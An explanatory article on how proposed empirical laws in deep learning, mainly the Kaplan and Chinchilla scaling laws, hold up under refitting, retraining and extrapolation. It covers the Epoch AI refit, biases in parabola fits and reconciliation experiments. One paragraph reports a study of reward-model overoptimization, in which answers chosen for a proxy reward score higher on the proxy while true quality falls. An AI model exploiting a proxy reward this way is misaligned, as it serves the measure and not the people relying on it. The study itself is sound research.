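# How well proposed empirical laws in deep learning survive replication and extrapolation

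## What an empirical law claims and how it can be tested

An empirical law in deep learning is a regularity that researchers measure across a set of trained neural networks and expect to hold for networks not yet trained. The best-known examples are scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a network's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. Developers rely on them because a large training run is expensive and usually happens only once. They train a range of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to choose the large model's size and predict its performance.

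Under other proposed laws, some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, bigger models do worse on certain tasks, or a single behavior changes in a regular way as training targets it. Forecasts about future AI systems, and some of the rules meant to govern them, are based on such curves. In every case, someone observed a pattern over a limited range and made a claim about what happens outside it.

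### Size, data, compute and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to make the function better at its task. A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. By convention, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

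Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. For a standard language model, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from a count by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) point out in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, that the rule may fail for models that read very long inputs. They also found that researchers differ on whether N includes the embedding, the part of the model that turns tokens into lists of numbers.

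Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over many positions. At a single position, the loss is 0 nats if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. A model with an average loss of 2 nats assigns the correct token a geometric mean probability of roughly one in seven.

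A quantity follows a power law when it is proportional to another quantity raised to a fixed exponent. Doubling the input then always multiplies the output by the same factor, and the points fall on a straight line whose slope is the exponent if both axes are logarithmic. Kaplan and colleagues found this pattern in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Loss fell as N^−0.076, where N is the parameter count, so each doubling of N multiplied the loss by 0.95.

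A pure power law cannot hold at every scale, because it approaches zero and the loss on real text does not. Even a perfect predictor could not know which of several reasonable words a writer was about to choose. The loss that no amount of scale can remove is called the irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their formulas but knew that the trends had to level off eventually. They estimated that their laws would contradict each other at around 10^12 parameters, where the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. They said this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

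### The formula and the best split of a budget

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters at DeepMind, and gave the irreducible loss a term of its own:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of data. The five constants come from fitting the formula to the measured losses.

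DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its successor Chinchilla used about the same compute, but had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected errors in the original fit, and its constants put E, the floor on the loss, at about 1.82 nats. For Gopher, the size term adds about 0.05 nats and the data term 0.13, which gives a loss of 2.00. For Chinchilla, the size term adds about 0.08 but the data term only 0.075, which gives 1.97. E makes up most of the loss in both models, and the difference between them comes entirely from the other two terms.

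To find the best division, hold C fixed. Then D = C/(6N), and the formula has a single unknown:

L = E + A·N^−α + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and swells the third. The minimum lies where the derivative with respect to N is zero, and that condition simplifies to

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, a one percent increase in parameters and a one percent increase in tokens should buy the same reduction in loss. If they did not, moving compute from one to the other would help. Putting D = C/(6N) back in and solving for N gives

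N_opt = G·(C/6)^a, where a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The best amount of data grows as C^b, with b = α/(α+β) = 1 − a.

The growth rate a depends only on α and β. A and B change the line's height but not its slope, and E has no effect on it. If α and β are equal, a is one half, and the ideal number of tokens per parameter is the same at every compute budget. Otherwise, this ratio changes with compute as C^(1−2a), so a rule of thumb such as "20 tokens per parameter" cannot hold at all scales.

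### Four families of claims

The longest-running argument is about the compute-optimal split, the division of a fixed compute budget between N and D that gives the lowest loss. Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent a at 0.73, which means that with ten times the compute, the model should be more than five times larger and the data not quite doubled. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 from three methods and recommended increasing both in about equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers who later retrained models traced the gap to differences in how the two groups counted parameters and ran their training.

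*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger models have. On simple arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, and then jumped. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped at 10^23 FLOP. The claim is about forecasting as well as ability, because extrapolating from the small models' scores would have given the wrong prediction for the larger ones.

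Inverse scaling means that performance on a task gets worse as the loss falls. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest for such tasks, tested the entries on models trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, and gave prizes to eleven of them. In one winning task, the model is told to repeat a sentence that contains a typo. Small models usually copy the typo, and larger ones more often correct it.

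Some laws describe a single behavior. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a developer selects answers with a reward model, a model trained on preferences to score answers in place of a human judge. In the simplest version, a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The study used scores from a second, larger reward model as the "true" quality, because human labels would have cost too much. True quality follows R = d(p − q·d), where p and q are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have drifted from the language model's usual ones. It rises at first, peaks at d = p/(2q) and then falls, even though the first reward model's score keeps rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still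 treats the result as the closest empirical precedent for newer theory.

### Five ways to test a law

Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, separate checks that reuse the original data from checks that collect new data. They call a study a replication only if either outcome would change one's confidence in the claim. If a failure would not change that confidence, the study tests how far the claim generalizes. Scaling laws need a finer division because they are fitted over a range of sizes using a particular training recipe, and a test can go outside that range or change the recipe.

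The easiest test is to refit the formula to losses that are already public, which requires no new training. If the refit doesn't reproduce the published constants, either the original fit contained a mistake or the data were never enough to determine the constants. Neither outcome reveals anything new about neural networks. The usual obstacle is access to code and data. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 19 came with analysis code and 17 with scores or saved models. Besiroglu and colleagues had to recover their 240 data points from the colors of the dots in a chart.

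Retraining means building new models by following the published procedure. A failure is harder to interpret here because the first result may have been a fluke, the second team may have made a mistake, or the result may depend on something that neither team thought important. Nosek and Errington give the example of Otto Loewi, who used frog hearts to show that nerves signal with chemicals. Others could not repeat the experiment until someone realized that Loewi had used winter frogs, whose hearts respond differently from those of summer frogs. In deep learning, the overlooked condition tends to be a setting such as the learning-rate schedule, which determines how quickly the parameter changes shrink over a training run. Eleven of the 51 papers in the survey did not describe the training setup at all.

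An extrapolation test keeps the training recipe the same and checks whether the law holds for larger models. A law that fails may still correctly describe the original models, but it is no use for planning a larger one. For example, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the eleven Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, performance worsened with model size but improved once the models were large enough. Only 13 of the 51 surveyed papers trained any model above 2 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a law can safely be extrapolated across.

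A test of transfer changes the training recipe by using new data, a new architecture or a new optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters). Kaplan and colleagues compared their relations to the ideal gas law, which holds for any gas regardless of its molecules. They also warned that some of their constants depended on how they had split text into tokens and had no fundamental meaning. A fair test therefore has to state in advance what should carry over, which could be the constants, the exponents or only the power-law form. If the transfer fails, the law may still hold for the original recipe, but nobody should use it to plan a model built with the new one.

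Prediction in advance means that researchers write down a forecast before they get the result. It can be combined with retraining, extrapolation or transfer. For example, Gao and colleagues chose their formula for selecting among n answers after seeing data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment at n = 60,000, and the formula held.

Philosophers disagree about whether data support a hypothesis more strongly when it predicted them than when it was built to fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the disagreement to William Whewell, who thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by luck, and John Stuart Mill, who thought that such successes impressed only the ignorant. Colin Howson gives a counterexample to the idea that data cannot support a hypothesis built to fit them. Someone who draws many tickets from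 an urn of black and white tickets and estimates the share of black ones has built a hypothesis entirely from the data, yet the data support it very well. This reasoning works for the urn because the statistical model is known, but it is an open question whether a scaling law's model, a power law with particular terms, still applies at larger scales.

Predicting results in advance also keeps researchers from tailoring a scaling law to them. Fitting a law involves many small choices, which researchers usually make after seeing the data. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and dropped two very small reward models that were off the trend. Kaplan and colleagues left one-layer networks out of their compute fits. Most of the surveyed papers that reported their number of data points had fewer than 50. These choices may all be sensible, but together they make a good fit to known data less impressive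 than it looks.

How much a successful prediction proves depends on what it could have ruled out. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model trained with Gopher's compute should be about a quarter of Gopher's size. They trained one such model, Chinchilla, which scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0. This result is strong evidence that Gopher was too big but weak evidence about the exact value of a, because the three methods gave optimal sizes from 40 to 70 billion parameters and the team tested only the top of that range. Chinchilla also used a different optimizer from Gopher's.

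### How an error in the exponent grows

The exact value of the exponent matters because its effect compounds as compute increases. Suppose that at 10^21 FLOP two laws both recommend a model of 2.9 billion parameters trained on 58 billion tokens, but one has a = 0.73 and the other a = 0.50.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Best model size if a = 0.73 | Best model size if a = 0.50 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
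| 10^21 | 2.9 billion | 2.9 billion | 1 |
| 10^22 | 16 billion | 9 billion | 1.7 |
| 10^23 | 83 billion | 29 billion | 2.9 |
| 10^24 | 450 billion | 91 billion | 4.9 |
| 10^25 | 2.4 trillion | 290 billion | 8.3 |

When compute grows by four orders of magnitude, the steeper law multiplies the best model size by about 830, and the other multiplies it by 100. At 10^25 FLOP, the steeper law gives 2.4 trillion parameters and 0.7 trillion tokens, or about 0.3 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 under the other law. If the refitted formula of Besiroglu and colleagues holds at that scale, the steeper law's model would end with a loss that the other law's allocation could reach with a quarter of the compute.

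The same disagreement is easy to miss inside the fitted range. Hoffmann and colleagues ran their fixed-budget experiments at 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP. Two lines with these slopes that cross in the middle of that range differ by only a factor of two at either end. The refitted formula predicts that, at 3×10^21 FLOP, a model twice the ideal size has a loss only 0.6 percent above the best possible.

An error of δ in a power law's exponent puts the prediction off by a factor of 10^(kδ) after extrapolation over k orders of magnitude. Even the three Chinchilla methods, whose exponents range from 0.46 to 0.50, differ by a factor of 1.4 in predicted model size after four orders of magnitude of compute.

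Forecasts of the loss itself have a similar weakness. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the five-constant formula to four published sets of training runs in the usual way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in each set, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits. Over a short range, a curve that falls slowly toward a low floor looks much like one that falls quickly toward a higher floor. Some of the difference came from poor optimization, since the usual method missed the best fit by 2 to 180 percent. But on a synthetic dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits, both provably within 1 percent of the best, whose forecasts still differed 75-fold.

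## Refitting published data: the compute-optimal ratio

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in three ways how best to split a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. The third estimate disagreed with the other two, so there was reason from the start to refit the data behind the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

### Three estimates from one set of runs

For the first estimate, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths. They interpolated the loss curves and found the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. They then fitted a power law to these models, in which the best model size grows as compute raised to the power a, and got a = 0.50.

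For the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each one. A larger model can be trained on fewer tokens within the same budget, so the loss first falls and then rises as model size increases. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to the loss as a function of the logarithm of model size and took its lowest point as the best size. A power law fitted to the nine best sizes gave a = 0.49.

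The third estimate came from fitting the formula L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses from both sets of experiments, then calculating the best split from the fitted constants. This gave a = 0.46. Only this method predicts the loss of a model that is not compute-optimal, which made its constants useful to other researchers.

At Gopher's compute budget, the first method gives an optimal model size of 67 billion parameters and the third gives 40 billion, although the three exponents look close. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to a slight curvature in the data. The best model size seemed to grow more slowly at high compute, and the third method gave more weight to the runs that used more compute.

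### The refit

Besiroglu and colleagues, then at the research group Epoch AI, did not have the losses from DeepMind's training runs, so they took them from a chart in DeepMind's paper. The paper's file stored the chart as vector graphics, which record the exact position and color of every dot. Each dot's position gave the run's compute and model size, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01, because the color scale had only 256 shades. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs, excluded five with unusually high losses, and fitted the same formula to the remaining 240.

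| | Original fit | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| a | 0.46 | 0.51 (0.02) |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

Only E and β changed by clearly more than the uncertainty allows, and the change in β is enough to alter the recommendation. With the original constants, Chinchilla's limited data adds 0.14 nats to its loss and its limited size adds 0.085, so the third method implied that Chinchilla, trained at 20 tokens per parameter, should have been smaller and trained on more tokens. With the refitted constants, the two penalties are almost equal, and all three methods agree.

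The original paper had also reported an 80 percent interval for a of only 0.454 to 0.455. Hoffmann and colleagues got it by bootstrapping, repeating the fit on random samples of the runs to see how much the answer varies. Besiroglu and colleagues did the same and found an interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times the published width. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would take 600,000 training runs, 2,500 times as many as the refit used. DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

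With correct confidence intervals, the refit is compatible with ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for compute budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more.

### Two causes

The first cause was rounding. The paper printed β as 0.28, but comments in its source file give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded value inflates the data penalty by 13 percent, or about 0.04 nats. That is more than the difference in loss that the refitted formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla. Rounding accounts for most of the misfit to the recovered data. The log-likelihood, where higher means a better fit, is 562 with the printed constants, 838 with the unrounded ones and 880 with the refitted ones.

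The rest came from the optimizer, the algorithm that searches for the best constants. It reduces the error step by step and stops when the gains fall below a preset threshold. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all their runs instead of adding them up. Averaging does not change which constants are best, but with 400 runs it makes every gain 400 times smaller. Their error measure also produced tiny numbers to begin with, since missing one run's loss by 1 percent counted for only about 0.00001, so the search stopped before it reached the best constants.

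The same fault explains the narrow interval. Each bootstrap fit stopped almost where it started, so all the fits produced nearly the same estimates. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the original paper's lead authors, confirmed this on Twitter after Besiroglu and colleagues released their first version. The disagreement can be explained without the curvature cited in the original paper.

The faulty constants did not affect Chinchilla itself, because its size matched the first two estimates. But Besiroglu and colleagues list studies that had used the constants to balance the cost of training a model against the cost of running it, to estimate carbon footprints, and to argue that developers might run out of text. Epoch AI had also used them in an upper bound on the compute needed to train a model that could replace human researchers.

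### Checking the replication

Derek Jones (2024) checked this replication in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf*, extracting the same data points by another method and getting model sizes that differed by about 10 percent. The chart's model-size axis has no tick marks, so the extracted sizes depend on a few reference points. Jones used a dashed line at 40 billion parameters and concluded that Besiroglu and colleagues had misjudged the height of the axis labels. In the corrected fit, A fell from 482 to 370 and α from 0.35 to 0.33, while β stayed at 0.37.

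Besiroglu replied that the line was at about 39.5 billion, and Jones confirmed a value of 39.55 billion from a second panel of the figure. This weakens the case for the correction, although the post still includes it. The label positions in the replication's code are evenly spaced, as a logarithmic axis requires, and also place the line at 39.55 billion. The original extraction therefore looks sound. Even if Jones's version were right, the constants would change by no more than about one standard error.

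The five discarded runs matter more. They had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of runs with similar compute. Including them raises β to 0.452 and changes B to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650. Besiroglu and colleagues report that their conclusions still hold and that the best ratio becomes 25.6. However, these values of α and β imply a = 0.57, not the 0.512 printed in the same table. With a = 0.57, the best ratio falls as compute grows, and at Gopher's budget the constants give about 6 tokens per parameter. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a = 0.57 from a fit to 217 of the recovered runs, all below 10^21 FLOP.

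Leaving out the five runs is defensible, since nobody would train a large model on so little data. But the agreement on 20 depends on excluding them, which would not be necessary if the formula described the whole range well.

The reported model sizes were also in some doubt. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the parameter counts of 50 Chinchilla models from their published dimensions. The standard formula gave a lower count than the Chinchilla paper reported for every model, by 7.4 percent on average and 15.2 percent at most. Counting five attention matrices per layer instead of the usual four reproduced the reported counts for 44 of the 50 models, but it is unclear why. Using the replication's code, Schaeffer and colleagues found a best ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter with all three sets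 of counts.

### Why parabolas give a biased answer

Many developers use the second method because fitting a parabola is easy and avoids a delicate search for five constants. Meta used it for Llama 3, and DeepSeek used it for its first language model. Czech and colleagues showed that the method gives a slightly wrong answer even when the data contain no noise and the Chinchilla formula is exactly true.

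The reason is the shape of the valley. Let w be the natural logarithm of a model's size divided by the best size for its budget. Under the Chinchilla formula, the loss above the floor is

P·e^(−αw) + Q·e^(βw)

where P and Q are the size and data penalties at the optimum. The first term makes the loss rise for models that are too small, and the second for models that are too large. If α equals β, the valley is symmetric and the parabola's lowest point is in the right place. If α is larger, the loss rises faster on the small side. A parabola has to be symmetric, so the best-fitting one shifts toward larger models and the method recommends too few tokens.

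The shift depends on α, β and the range of sizes tested, but not on the compute budget, so it changes every estimate by the same factor and leaves the exponent *a* correct. With Chinchilla's published exponents, the recommended number of tokens is 0.3 percent too low when sizes range from half to twice the optimum, and 5.1 percent too low when they range from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. If one exponent is three times the other, which some published fits come close to, the error over the wider range reaches 23 percent.

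A second bias arises because researchers have to guess, before training, which model size will give the lowest loss at each budget. If the sizes they test are centered too high or too low by the same factor at every budget, the fitted exponent is again correct. If the guess gets worse as budgets grow, the exponent is also wrong, and the error grows with extrapolation. In simulations that combined both biases, fits to budgets of 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP missed the best number of tokens at 10^24 FLOP by up to 35 percent.

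To estimate the cost in practice, Czech and colleagues recovered the Llama 3 runs from Meta's published chart. Their parabola fit reproduced Meta's exponent for data, 0.537. Extrapolated to the 3.8×10^25 FLOP that Meta spent on the largest Llama 3 model, it gave a token count about 60 percent higher than a direct fit of the five-constant formula. Training on the extra tokens would waste 6.5 percent of the compute, worth about $1.4 million (90 percent interval $412,000 to $2.9 million). The cost is small relative to the error in tokens because, for a fixed amount of compute, loss rises slowly near the optimum.

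Most of this waste comes from where the runs were placed, not from the mathematical bias. When Czech and colleagues simulated Llama 3 with a known formula and a deliberately drifting guess, the cost was only 0.2 percent, or $39,000. The real runs were placed worse than the simulated ones. Once the team removed points far from the center and budgets where the valley was barely visible, the parabolas and the direct fit gave nearly the same answer. So for a text model whose exponents are nearly equal, the main practical concern is where to place the runs. Models that mix text with audio or images often have less equal exponents, and two simulated examples wasted 8 and 10 percent of the budget.

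Czech and colleagues also explain why the direct fit is easy to get wrong. Near the best fit, changing A or B hardly affects the error, while changing α or β affects it a great deal. In one example, the error surface curved 350 billion times more sharply in one direction than in another. An optimizer can therefore meet its stopping rule after it has found good values for the exponents but before it has found good values for A and B. They fix this by searching only over α and β and using ordinary least squares to solve for E, A and B, which it does exactly once the exponents are fixed. This reduces the search from five numbers to two and the ratio of curvatures to about 11.

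### What most papers leave out

Hoffmann and colleagues had published their error measure, algorithm and starting values, yet nobody found the fault for two years. Most scaling-law papers give readers less to check. Of the 51 that Li and colleagues surveyed, 23 do not describe how they fitted the curve, 22 do not describe how they evaluated the models, and 15 do not define the variables in their equation, including how they counted parameters or compute. Six give no quantified law, and some of these draw a trend line without explaining how it was derived.

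Li and colleagues propose a checklist that covers the formula, the training setup, the data collection and the fit. The items for the fit are the objective, the algorithm, its settings and its starting point. An author who followed the checklist closely would have had to state whether the objective summed or averaged the errors. The checklist cannot help with older papers that released neither code nor losses. For those, the best hope is still a chart from which readers can recover the data points.

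### Testing the formula itself

Earlier work took the Chinchilla formula as given and argued about its constants. Researchers can now use large public sets of training runs to test the formula itself, by fitting several candidate formulas to the low-compute runs and comparing how well they predict the high-compute ones.

Because the Chinchilla formula adds its two penalties, doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is small or large. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skaling* on Farseer, a public set of 404 runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and found that extra data helped larger models more. The additive formula fitted well in the middle of the range but was off by several percent at the extremes, where models had far too much or far too little data for their size. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues set aside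 lie at one of those extremes.

Videau and colleagues, who work at Meta, added one constant, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. With any other value, the effect of data depends on model size, as in the older formula of Kaplan and colleagues. On the Farseer data, the best-fitting k was about 0.41.

For the main test, they sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter, held out the eight runs in each group that used the most compute (112 in all), and fitted each formula to the rest. The Chinchilla formula missed the held-out losses by 2.34 percent on average, the new one by 0.60 percent, and Farseer's own nine-constant formula by 0.80 percent. Between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, where a compute-optimal model would normally fall, the Chinchilla formula did worst, with an error of 3.47 percent. By comparison, the losses that the refitted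 Chinchilla constants predict for Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 1.3 percent.

This was hard to foresee from the fit inside the range, where the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5 percent of the variation in losses not used to fit it.

The result does not hold on every dataset. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k came out much closer to 1 and the new formula did about as well as the old one. Under the new formula, the optimal number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows on Farseer, but rises on 134 runs that Meta trained itself. One order of magnitude beyond the Farseer data, the two formulas already give optimal ratios that differ about tenfold. If these results are right, no single ratio holds across datasets and scales, and the ratio of 20 is specific to DeepMind's data and recipe. Czech and colleagues' dollar figure is also less certain than it looks, because they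 calculated it by assuming that a fit of the additive formula is correct.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, changed the formula in a different way. They distinguish the number of unique tokens, D, from the number seen during training, T, which is larger when a developer repeats data. Their formula is

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that guesses at random, which is 10.37 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The loss predicted by the formula can never exceed L₀. Here, a is a fitted constant, unrelated to the exponent for model size. The third term of h penalizes overfitting and grows when a model is large relative to its unique data. The Chinchilla formula has no such penalty, and its predicted loss goes to infinity as the amount of data approaches zero.

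Bryant and Liu refitted both formulas to five published sets of language-model runs, each time holding out roughly the tenth of the runs that used the most compute. The typical errors, converted to approximate percentages, were as follows.

| Published runs | Chinchilla formula | Bryant and Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Training on repeated data | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| Up to 640 tokens per parameter | 3.7% | 1.4% |
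| Kaplan-style learning-rate schedule | 9.8% | 6.3% |
| Farseer | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The new formula also had the lower error on all five sets when Bryant and Liu held out the runs with the most data instead. The result is least certain for models with up to 640 tokens per parameter. When they resampled the runs, the new formula beat the Chinchilla formula in 86 percent of the samples for that set, compared with at least 94 percent for the other four. On a small language model trained on children's stories, the Chinchilla formula and two older formulas predicted the runs that used the most compute better than the new formula did.

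On the original Chinchilla data, Videau and colleagues saw little to gain, while Bryant and Liu cut the error by two thirds. Neither study tested the other's formula. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) propose a third, far more general formula that also covers settings such as the learning rate. They too report better extrapolation than earlier formulas.

All of these teams tested on held-out runs that already existed, which is a weaker test than a forecast made before training. Still, a formula that lets model size and data interact did better than the additive formula on all five public datasets, and Videau and colleagues measured such an interaction without assuming any formula. The evidence against the additive formula as an exact law is strong, but no particular successor has strong support. Near the ratios and budgets already tested, the additive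 formula is off by only a few percent.

### What refitting cannot find

A refit uses losses that someone else measured, so it inherits every mistake made in training the models. The study by Kaplan and colleagues is the clearest example. Its raw data are not public, but a refit would probably not have helped anyway. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every model, however long it trained. Partway through a schedule meant for 130 billion tokens, a model's loss is higher than it would be if the schedule ended at that point, so training on less data looks worse than it is. Because this error is systematic, the points can still fall on a smooth curve, and a correct fit would give a misleading exponent.

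Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much an error of this kind can change the fit. They added a constant to every Chinchilla model's parameter count, or subtracted one, and refitted the formula. Leaving out the embedding parameters is roughly like subtracting a constant. With shifts of up to 40 million parameters, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. The smallest model has 42 million parameters. The best ratio of tokens to parameters, which had been nearly constant across compute budgets, then rose or fell steeply with compute. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio, but it still stayed nearly constant as compute increased.

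Someone who had only the distorted numbers could fit them well but could not tell which trend was real. Li and colleagues recount that researchers had to train new models to find out which settings led to Kaplan's exponent of 0.73.

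## Retraining the models: why two laws disagreed

Before anyone retrained the models, Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 had already helped determine the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to train very large models on relatively little data and to stop well before the loss leveled off. OpenAI's GPT-3, released the same year, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, trained on about one token per parameter.

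Developers did not follow it to the letter. Kaplan's formula for the best model size,

N_opt = 1.3 billion × (C / 8.64×10^19)^0.73,

gives about 520 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute and 730 billion for Gopher's. Both models were less than half the recommended size, and Gopher was still far too large.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks with a quarter of the parameters and about the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it also beat GPT-3, the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal model could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, so developers later trained models on well over the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter.

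Chinchilla's success did not explain why the 2020 law was wrong. The two teams had used different data, tokenizers, learning-rate schedules and ways of counting compute, and any of these could have changed the exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed Kaplan's use of one schedule for every model. They showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but did not show that it changes the best model size.

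### Removing the differences one at a time

Porian and colleagues first reproduced Kaplan's 2020 result, then corrected the setup step by step. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and compared them at twelve compute budgets between 1.25×10^16 and 2.6×10^19 FLOP. They did more than 900 training runs on two datasets: OpenWebText2, which resembles Kaplan's data, and RefinedWeb, which resembles about half of DeepMind's data. The reproduction was not exact, because the architecture followed Meta's more recent Llama models, but the team matched Kaplan's learning-rate schedule and batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each update).

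The exponent to reproduce was 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had measured directly before lowering it to 0.73 to correct for their large batch size. The last column below extrapolates the RefinedWeb fit to Chinchilla's compute, 5.88×10^23 FLOP.

| Setup | a, OpenWebText2 | a, RefinedWeb | Best model size at Chinchilla's compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.864 | 0.835 | 3 trillion (3–4 trillion) |
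| Last layer's compute counted | 0.699 | 0.706 | 787 billion (630–916 billion) |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 | 292 billion (249–355 billion) |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each budget | 0.574 | 0.571 | 183 billion (152–240 billion) |
| Optimizer tuned, constant learning rate | 0.518 | 0.497 | 77 billion (70–86 billion) |

The tuned setup keeps the corrections to the last layer and the warmup but drops the learning rate decay. The optimal model size it yields is within 10 percent of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters.

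The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer's compute out of their count, perhaps because it shared its parameters with the embedding, which they also left out. Among the retrained models, this layer accounts for roughly 10 percent of the compute in the larger ones and 90 percent in the smaller ones.

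Suppose the best model size grows 100-fold when compute grows 10,000-fold, so that the true exponent a is 0.50. If the parameter count includes 10 percent of the smallest model and 90 percent of the largest, both size and compute appear to grow nine times more than they do. Size then appears to grow 900-fold and compute 90,000-fold, which gives an apparent exponent of about 0.60 instead of 0.50.

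Warmup is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate climbs to its maximum. Kaplan's team gave every model 3,000 steps of it, about 1.6 billion tokens. At small budgets, that was longer than the best models should have trained in total, so they needed extra tokens to get through the warmup. On a fixed budget, more tokens means a smaller model, so the best size started out too low and then rose too fast once budgets were large enough for the warmup not to matter. Porian and colleagues set the warmup to one token per parameter, so a 5-million-parameter model warms up over 5 million tokens.

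Hoffmann and colleagues had thought it essential to match the learning-rate decay to each compute budget, but doing so lowered the exponent by only 0.03. At these budgets, no compute-optimal model trained for more than 10 billion tokens. The learning rate falls by less than 1.5 percent over the first 10 billion tokens of a 131-billion-token schedule, so Kaplan's compute-optimal models had in effect trained at a constant rate. A constant rate raises the loss but has little effect on which model size is best. Even so, lowering the exponent by 0.03 cuts the predicted best size at Chinchilla's compute by more than a third, because the law is extrapolated so far.

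The rest of the gap came from settings that suited large models better than small ones. Kaplan's batches held 524,288 tokens each. A 5-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter sees 100 million tokens, enough for only about 190 updates. Porian and colleagues tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate on small models and found that the best batch size grows roughly as the two-thirds power of model size, while the best learning rate shrinks as the one-third power. Small batches worked well only if the optimizer averaged its gradient statistics over more steps. The team tuned these settings only on RefinedWeb, but the same settings also brought the exponent on OpenWebText2 close to 0.50.

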